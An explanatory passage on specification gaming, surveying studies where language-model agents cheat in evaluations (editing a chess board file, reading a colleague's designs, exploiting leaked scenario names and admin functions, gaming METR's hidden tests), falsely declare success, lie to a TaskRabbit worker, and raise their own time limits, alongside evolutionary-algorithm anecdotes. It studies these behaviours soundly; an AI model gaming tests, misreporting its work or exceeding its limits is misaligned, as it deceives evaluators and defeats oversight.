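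An agent may also write one thing and do another. Phan, Yang and colleagues (*CheatBench*, 2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to design a protein, supposedly so that a manager could assess its ability. A leftover log showed where a colleague had stored some designs. After the checking software rejected seven of the model's own designs, the model found the colleague's file and wrote that it shouldn't look, because using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities. Its next command displayed the beginning of the file. The written reasoning is unusually clear evidence that the model recognised the problem, but someone who read only that reasoning would have concluded that the model behaved well.

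Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing what an agent does in two nearly identical situations. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, a model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. One message recommends a better email assistant, which would replace the model, while another version of it recommends a better assistant for the chat program Slack. If the model hid the first version in 50 per cent of trials and the second in 20 per cent (invented figures), the 30-point difference would suggest that it was protecting its own position, regardless of what it had written.

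*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes another test that doesn't rely on stated reasoning. Researchers give a model mathematics problems with a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer, then replace the hint with a wrong one. If the model now gets the problem wrong, it was probably copying the hint. The test doesn't show whether the model thought it was allowed to use the hint.

### Chess against an unbeatable engine

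The best-known test of this kind is a 2025 study by Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research. They told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program that plays much better than any of the models or any human. According to Fortune (2025), the models always played Black and entered their moves through a shell, an interface for giving a computer text commands. Some models also used the shell to get moves from another copy of Stockfish, and others used it to overwrite the game's files.

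TIME reports that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each of seven models and gave the models a scratchpad for their reasoning. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 37 per cent of trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of its trials, which is about one in six of its hacking attempts. Older models such as GPT-4o tried only after the researchers gave them hints, while o1 and o3-mini, two newer OpenAI models, didn't try.

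These rates are rough. Ladish told TIME that developers often change their models without telling users, so a later test could give different results. o1-preview hacked more often in preliminary tests, but the rate fell before the final study, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its restrictions. R1 probably had less chance to succeed than o1-preview, because heavy demand made it unstable and the researchers couldn't give it as much time to think.

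In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote that its task was to beat a strong opponent, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded where each piece stood, giving itself a dominant position, and the engine resigned.

In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who objected that it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to call this cheating. In Bergstrom's view, the model had solved the task with the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. López adds that the researchers hadn't properly instructed the models to keep to legal moves. If the models had broken the rules despite proper instructions, he would consider it a real failure of alignment, meaning a failure to act as the designers intended.

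A defender of the study can reply that people who arrange a chess game don't normally have to forbid players to edit the board. O1-preview's words also show that it could tell winning from winning fairly, but not that it expected the researchers to object. A model given an unbeatable opponent and access to a shell might reasonably conclude that it was being tested on hacking, and could then have written the same sentence. The quotation is good evidence that the model knew the norms of chess, but weaker evidence that it knowingly exploited the game.

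Later work supports the critics' view that the prompt matters. In September 2026, Dean Valentine published a variant of the test for newer models, with a prompt that asked them to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". Phan and colleagues thought this left it unclear whether a model could get help from a chess engine. They reran the test with only that sentence changed, asking the model to demonstrate "chess ability with other players" instead, and cheating fell sharply.

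The behaviour didn't disappear, though. CheatBench includes games of chess and Go in which the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model, so it has a real chance of winning honestly. A configuration file contains the address of a game engine, and Phan and colleagues count calling the engine as cheating. Across both games, Claude Opus 5.5 never called it, GPT-6 Astra did in 25 per cent of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in all of them.

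These rates depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, as well as on the model. Phan and colleagues normally used the harness that each model's developer provides. When they ran Astra in a general-purpose harness instead, its rate in the board games rose from 25 to 57.5 per cent, but the same change lowered the rate for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from about 31 to 14 per cent.

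### Leaked names in CausalGame

The chess researchers were looking for exploits, but Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGame*, found one by accident while testing whether language models can identify causes. The agent designs drones by dividing defensive strength among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in small batches to gather evidence, then submits one final design, which the researchers test on a fleet of 1,000.

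Each scenario contains a trap. In one group, a working antenna makes a drone easier for enemies to detect, so the drones that return tend to have damaged antennas. An agent that sees only the returning drones may strengthen the antenna, which makes detection more likely. The agent is supposed to find the hidden cause through experiments.

During early runs, some agents' reports seemed suspiciously well informed. Chen and colleagues traced the information to the interface the agents used to play. When an agent asked which actions were available, the reply included the scenario's internal name, which could reveal the trap. One name contained the words "trap" and "env shift", and an agent correctly wrote in its log that conditions would probably shift between the exploration stage and the final test. It had inferred this from the name rather than from its data.

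Among the thirteen affected models, the share of trials in which an agent repeated the hidden name in its final report ranged from 20 per cent for Grok 4.20 to 62 per cent for GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stronger models generally did this more often. On these trials, access to the name raised the drones' survival rate by an average of 18.5 percentage points, with a range of 9 to 28 across models.

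GLM-5.1 gained most, rising from 66 to 94 per cent. The name alone can hardly explain a result that high, because Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible designs survive only 78 to 85 per cent of the time. The agent may have had other leaked information, or these trials may have been unusually easy. The average gain is still large enough that the leak could distort a comparison between models.

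Repeating a leaked name is weak evidence that an agent knowingly exploited the leak. The name came with the answer to a permitted request, so an agent could easily mistake it for part of the briefing. An agent that recognised the leak and wanted to benefit from it secretly would have had good reason to leave the name out of its report. The percentages therefore measure how often agents mentioned the name, which may be more or less often than they used it.

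DeepSeek V4 Pro provides stronger evidence that agents can tell what the designer meant. In a version where agents also had a shell, it often listed everything the simulator's interface could do, then used functions meant for administrators to get the true settings of the experiment. In some sessions it tried to reset the game after a failed final submission, so it presumably understood that the submission was meant to be final. But the same model never called the engine in CheatBench's board games, so a model that looks for a way around one game may not take a similar opportunity in another.

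Chen and colleagues then hid the scenario names and blocked access to the administrators' functions. All their main results come from this repaired version. The best model had a survival rate of 68 per cent.

CausalGame also shows that agents can misreport their own work. In 39 sessions, an agent declared success although its design had fallen clearly short of the target. GLM-4.7 declared its mission complete before seeing the result, which was 50.1 per cent against a target of 75. Agents' explanations of why they did something can therefore be wrong too.

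### When the instructions forbid it

The main innocent explanation for the agents' behaviour in the chess study is that they assumed whatever the prompt didn't forbid was allowed. An explicit prohibition rules this out. An agent that uses a forbidden trick may still have misunderstood the instruction or lost track of it during a long task, so the result is strong evidence of knowing exploitation but not proof.

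In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) made prohibitions easy to test by planting exploits in 21 text games. Their software automatically records whether an agent opens a hidden solution file, uses a planted bug, or reads or edits its opponent's instructions. In Wordle, for example, the bug accepts words that are too short and fills in the missing letters correctly.

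Roth and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt for three single-player puzzles. One gave only the rules, one told the agent to follow them, and one explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour. All five models used the exploits less often as the prompts became stricter, but even the strictest prompts didn't reduce the rate to zero. Threats had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when the prompt said that the agent's existence depended on winning.

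Roth and colleagues also consider whether the hacks were intentional. They compare the agents to a child who has learned the rules of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs, but still occasionally makes the illegal move of putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One of their planted bugs permits this move, so a weak model could trigger it by mistake. An agent might also open a solution file out of curiosity.

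They answer partly with transcripts in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them. They also ran series of ten Wordle games in which the agent remembered the earlier games, and found that an agent that had opened the solution file once almost always did so again. This repetition makes an accident unlikely, which suggests that the agent chose the behaviour. It doesn't show that the agent recognised an exploit, because an agent that sincerely believed it was allowed to read the file would have just as much reason to return to it.

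Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used more specific prohibitions that named the exploit they were looking for. In one setting, a model has to meet a sales quota and can do so only by recording invalid sales. Instructing it not to do this brought the exploit rate close to zero. Similar instructions made much less difference in two programming settings. The researchers add that nobody could write such exact prohibitions in ordinary use, because people don't know all the possible exploits beforehand.

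Phan and colleagues leave most of their prohibitions unstated. They argue that an explicit ban turns the test into one of instruction-following and warns the agent that somebody may be checking. They instead describe situations, such as a job interview, in which most people would understand that they had to do their own work. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to work independently generally reduced cheating but did not stop it, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often with the reminder than without it. Agents that wrote that they might be in an honesty test did not cheat less than the others.

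Explicitly banning a strategy makes it easier to argue that the agent knew the designer did not want it, but the ban may also reduce the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Leaving the expectation unstated is closer to ordinary use, though critics can always argue that the agent understood the situation differently.

Such behaviour also occurs outside staged tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues report that reward gaming contributed to the breach.

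### One model, three time horizons

How researchers treat exploits can also determine how capable a model appears. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises such tests as a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this length is the time a skilled person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

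METR counts a model as cheating if it gets a better result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. The model doesn't have to know that it is doing anything wrong. Among other things, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests and extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

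How researchers score cheating affects a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, completing three honestly, failing three and cheating on four. If the cheating attempts count as failures, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the researchers discard them, the model has succeeded on three of the remaining six tasks, or 50%, and the horizon is equal to their length.

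METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its Claude Mythos. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded the cheating attempts, and to more than 270 hours, or almost seven weeks of full-time work, when it counted them as successes.

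METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The highest includes credit for work the model didn't do, and it is far above the range that METR thinks its tasks can measure reliably.

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, though it seems fairer. Even after METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the estimate of 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be a biased sample if the model cheated mostly on the tasks it found hardest.

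The standard rule gives the narrowest interval, from 5 to 40 hours. It counts cheating as failure, so it can underestimate the ability of a model that might have succeeded without cheating. It also depends on METR noticing the cheating, since any cheating that METR misses counts as success.

METR therefore relied instead on OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI, which suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. Under its confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the evaluation, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions.

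METR also praises OpenAI for not training the model against its chain of thought, because penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider whether the model had improved or had only learned to avoid detection.

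## What the game cases show about AI systems in general

Researchers often cite cases like box surfing as evidence about AI systems that have nothing to do with games. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents that learn or search in games repeatedly do things their designers did not foresee.
2. The cause is general. Designers implement less than they mean, and agents search whatever the designers implemented.
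3. The same thing happens outside games.
4. Stronger agents find more of these unforeseen behaviours.

The game cases show that AI systems can do things their designers did not foresee. The superweapons in Elite Dangerous, which got some of the most alarming headlines, are not evidence of this, because the NPCs had no part in producing them.

### Two collections of surprises

Much of the evidence that agents surprise their designers comes from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with simulated evolution. Dharna and colleagues published a sequel in August 2026, with 26 accounts that cover other kinds of machine learning.

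The older collection includes an anecdote about NERO, a 2005 game whose NPCs, unlike those in Elite Dangerous, evolved while people played. Players put up walls so that their robots would learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine, and the developers had to fix the bug.

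These stories were selected for being surprising, which is an obvious objection to generalising from them. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. The call for the newer collection was for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organise both collections, so the two are not independent.

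Neither collection gives the number of experiments its surprises came from, so neither can be used to estimate how common such surprises are. If the 90 submissions came from 1,000 experiments, at least 9 per cent of the experiments produced a surprise worth reporting, but if they came from 100,000, the known rate is only 0.09 per cent.

But ordinary scientific papers leave out many surprises, though nobody knows how many. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat a surprise as an obstacle, fix the bug and report only the final, successful experiment. They suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but its results would still depend on what the researchers chose to report.

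A few well-documented exceptions are enough to show that foresight is not a reliable limit on what a system will do, even if we don't know how many systems they were drawn from, but they are not enough to estimate how likely a new system is to do something unforeseen or how much harm it would do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about much larger risks: research on badly specified objectives can establish that particular failures occur, but it doesn't give a probability of human extinction.

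Designers can often foresee that an agent will exploit something without foreseeing what. According to Dharna and colleagues, most experienced developers now expect a reward function to have loopholes. A researcher could have predicted that the hide-and-seek agents would find some fault in the physics, but the prediction wouldn't have been specific enough to prevent box surfing. Nearly every exploit looks obvious once someone has explained it, which can make it seem that the designers should have seen it coming. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this hindsight bias, and add that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still get comical results from new experiments.

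### Why search finds what designers leave out

A very small task shows most clearly that designers implement less than they mean. GenProg repairs other programs by evolution, keeping the changes that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list contains no numbers out of order, so the program passed. A human programmer would have known without being told that the output should contain the numbers from the input.

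No agent tries everything, so the other half of the premise, that agents search whatever the designers implemented, is too strong. Much of what an agent could do earns no reward, and what it finds also depends on how much of the space of possible solutions each kind of behaviour takes up.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small robots with two wheels and two light sensors to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot steers towards the light with small corrections. Many of the evolved robots instead approached the light by spinning in lopsided circles.

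The researchers found that an extremely large share of the possible settings made a robot spin, while only a tiny share produced the textbook solution, which needed a delicate balance. Evolution was therefore much more likely to find spinning. Spinning was also better in some ways, because it still worked at high speeds and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

A search tends to start with solutions that are easy to hit by chance, whereas an engineer tends to start with ones that are easy to understand. The two can therefore arrive at different behaviours even when the designers have made no mistake. This explains welcome surprises as well as exploits, so an unforeseen result doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

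### A fusion reactor and an accidental radio

Games are artificial, and many of the simulators researchers use are cheaply built and poorly tested. In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. The algorithm almost immediately found solutions with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. Better software would have prevented this, and the solutions would not have worked on a real aircraft.

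This case is mostly evidence about a bad simulator. The best example of one that isn't comes from a tokamak, a fusion research machine that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot gas, called plasma, away from its walls. Duval, Fasoli and colleagues (2023) explain in workshop slides that engineers traditionally decide which combination of coils will control each property of the plasma, such as its position, and then design and tune separate controllers. Their learned controller replaced these with a single policy that, 10,000 times a second, read about 100 magnetic sensors and sent out 19 voltage commands.

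The researchers trained the controller in a simulated tokamak before trying it on a real one in Switzerland. According to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, each plasma shape needed its own reward function, and if the plasma hit the wall, the agent received a penalty and the run ended.

The controller kept the real plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, said in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that it did so partly with coils "that were not meant to keep the plasma stable". This put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the control strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared something would eventually break. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new version controlled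 the plasma without the strain.

This use of the coils resulted from a missing constraint, like the unlimited dagger trade in the earlier shopkeeper example. Any engineer on the project would have known not to use them this way, so nobody had written a rule against it. The strategy worked on the real machine, unlike the trick of extinguishing fireballs in the imitation of Doom, which failed in the real game. A faulty simulator therefore can't explain it, although a simulator that penalised mechanical strain might have prevented it.

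Dharna and colleagues describe the other well-known case, which did not involve a simulator. In 2002 Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits on a board of switches and transistors. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles a second. They left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, so that evolution would have to find an unusual design. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to the target, and steadiness.

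One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory rather than generating its own wave. Evolution had connected the metal tracks on the board so that they worked as an antenna. Each measurement lasted only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the stray signals were steady enough over that time to score well.

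So the score was faulty, as in NetHack, and the environment was larger than the researchers had assumed, because it included the neighbouring computers. But Bird and Layzell had set out to see whether evolution would exploit the physical quirks of its hardware, so they must have expected an unusual result, even if they didn't expect a radio.

A system can still have undiscovered faults after long use. People had played Q\*bert for decades before an agent found a bug that made the platforms blink. Lehman and colleagues report that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it.

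The tokamak and radio experiments show that the pattern extends to physical machines. These are only two experiments, and specialists were watching both closely enough to notice the strange behaviour. A system in everyday use may have fewer opportunities to behave strangely, but there may also be nobody with the equipment to detect it.

### Do stronger agents find more?

The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle is the best evidence that stronger agents find more exploits, since earlier agents had missed the trick. Chen and colleagues similarly found that stronger models generally repeated the leaked scenario name more often in CausalGame. But they also report that CausalGame scores correlate only weakly with existing capability benchmarks. A model can be strong at one kind of task and weak at another, so anyone claiming that stronger agents find more exploits needs to specify what the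 agents are stronger at.

In the phantom crafting case, however, the Minecraft agent with more practice in the early game avoided the glitch, while the less prepared agent was fooled by it.

Very weak agents can also defeat a careful test if there are enough of them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria wanted to study how tiny self-copying programs coped with mutations. To try to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, he had his software test each mutated program in isolation and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

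The copying rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the isolated test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves whenever those inputs appeared. He replaced them with random inputs like those in the normal environment. The programs then evolved to do the work that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. A program that did it half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it survived, it could still copy itself faster than its ancestors. Ofria solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors there.

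Mutation and selection over many generations produced the behaviour of these programs, none of which could have understood a test in any ordinary sense. How much a system searches can therefore matter as much as how capable each agent is.

A more skilled agent can use more exploits, but it also earns more from doing the task properly, which may be why the better-prepared Minecraft agent did not use phantom tables. Skill only helps to prevent an exploit if doing the task well earns more than the exploit does. Circling in CoastRunners earned more than finishing the race, so no amount of racing skill would have made the agent stop.

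Stronger agents can probably find more exploits, but they don't necessarily use more. Whether a language model uses an exploit also depends on what its training has taught it about unwelcome behaviour. In the board games of CheatBench, recent models from different companies ranged from never calling the forbidden engine to calling it every time, which their strength alone would not predict.

### Stories that grow in the telling

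Another reason for caution is that people exaggerate. In 2023 the press reported that GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had hired a human to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The Alignment Research Center, which was testing whether the model could copy itself to new computers without help, had given it a budget and internet access. When a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

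Dharna and colleagues compared this story with the full report on the test. The researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring a worker. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher clicked the links and typed the text. The researcher also nudged the model's reasoning when it got stuck. The model generated the excuse about poor eyesight itself. So the story is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie nobody had asked for, but not that the idea of recruiting people came from the model. The testers concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably replicate by itself.

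Some reported cases never happened, such as the popular legend about Gandhi in Civilization, a 1991 strategy game in which players compete with computer-controlled leaders. According to the legend, Gandhi had an aggression rating of 1, the lowest in the game, and adopting democracy lowered it by 2. The program supposedly stored the rating as an unsigned byte, which can only hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the rating wrapped around to 255 instead of falling to −1. This supposedly made Gandhi threaten everyone with nuclear weapons.

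The legend's exact and technically plausible mechanism probably helped it spread. NZ Skeptics' *Nuclear Gandhi* (2022) notes that teachers have used the legend to warn programmers about choosing the wrong data type, including in courses at Harvard, and that many players claimed to have experienced the bug themselves.

Sid Meier, the game's lead designer, denies it in his memoir, which Gaming Retro quotes: "The overflow error never happened at all." According to GAMINGbible, he says he did not use unsigned characters for the leaders' traits, and he traces the legend to an entry a user made up on TV Tropes in 2012. Meier had given vaguer answers before, telling The Day it was "almost fun to keep mysterious". His denial comes decades after he wrote the game, but somebody with the source code could check his technical reason.

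The press credited the NPCs in Elite Dangerous with something a bug had done. People who repeated the Gandhi legend made the opposite mistake by blaming a bug for something that had not occurred.

Both collections try to avoid this problem by going back to the people who did the work. Sixteen of the 26 accounts in the newer collection were new, and Lehman and colleagues describe theirs as first-hand and fact-checked. Details can still change. The researchers who trained the Q\*bert agent first reported that it lost a life when it lured an enemy off the pyramid, but earned enough points to gain another. The 2018 collection, which two of them co-wrote, instead attributes the trick to a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. This changes the explanation from a loophole in the scoring to an implementation bug.

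Errors of this size don't undermine the argument, because in both accounts training selected the trick and nobody had planned it. Many untrue stories like Nuclear Gandhi would undermine it, but the main cases don't rest on anecdotes alone. Baker and colleagues published measurements of how their hide-and-seek agents changed, and Ha and Schmidhuber measured how badly their Doom agent did in the real game.

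### What limits an agent if foresight doesn't

An AI system's unexpected strategies are limited to the actions available to it. The tokamak controller could only set 19 voltages. When the team took away some of the coils, the dangerous strategy became impossible, and nobody had to predict what the controller would try next. AlphaGo's move on the fifth line was unexpected, but AlphaGo could only choose where to place its stones.

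Limits of this kind are more dependable than foresight, provided that designers know what the system can affect, which they sometimes don't. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm that had learned to move a small box around a table. Researchers then disabled the gripper's ability to open and close, expecting the arm to push the box about clumsily. The search found a way to strike the box at an angle that forced the fingers open and left the box held firmly between them.

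Programs that write and run code are especially hard to limit, because the limits are often written in code too. The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run experiments and write papers, had two hours for each run. Dharna and colleagues report that after one experiment reached the limit, the system changed the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster. FunSearch, which evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, once produced a program that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make the test easier. In both cases, the researchers had put the limit or the answer somewhere the program could access.

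These examples support a narrower conclusion than the original one. A system may do things its designers did not foresee, but only within the limits of what it can actually affect, which may be more than they believe. A Go program can affect only the board, but nobody could list everything that a language-model agent with a command line and an internet connection can affect.

### New strategies and new capabilities

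An unanticipated strategy is a new use of abilities the designers knew the agent had, while an unanticipated capability is an ability they did not know it had. Box surfing was an unanticipated strategy, because OpenAI had built agents that could move, grab boxes and climb ramps. The tokamak controller also used coils its designers knew it could operate.

Most of the game cases are of this kind, so they only indirectly support the idea that AI systems will develop abilities nobody expected. The robot arm shows how an unintended strategy can produce an unexpected ability. Researchers had removed its ability to grasp, and a new strategy restored it. Someone who had tested only the broken gripper would have wrongly reported that the robot could not pick things up.

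Designers can also misjudge what the parts they supply can do. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that designed quantum optics experiments from simulated laboratory equipment. He gave it two crystals that each produce pairs of entangled photons, with three possible colours for each pair, and assumed that together they could produce at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a design with 10. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he didn't know about, in which either crystal could be the source of the photons and the uncertainty about which one it was contributed to the entanglement.

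The debate about unexpected capabilities in large language models has mostly concerned "emergent abilities", skills that only larger models have. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time, it will get the whole number right about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit, that rises to 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent, to 60 per cent. The model's accuracy on single digits improves gradually, but its score seems to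 jump from near zero. A score that gives partial credit would show much smoother progress.

This objection is strong against the claim that something in the model changes suddenly, but weaker against the claim that useful abilities can take people by surprise. A program with one wrong character may not run at all, so for many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Smooth progress on another measure helps researchers anticipate an ability only if they were already tracking that measure and knew what it implied.

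The term is still used after the original dispute, partly because people now use it more loosely. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues cited Wei and colleagues for "capabilities not explicitly trained for and not present in smaller models". This definition doesn't involve sudden jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection doesn't affect it. It also leaves out whether anyone could have predicted the ability, which matters most for the argument about foresight. Overall trends are easier to forecast than specific abilities. METR used the long-term trend in AI to judge roughly how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was, but that kind of trend doesn't show which abilities the next model will have.
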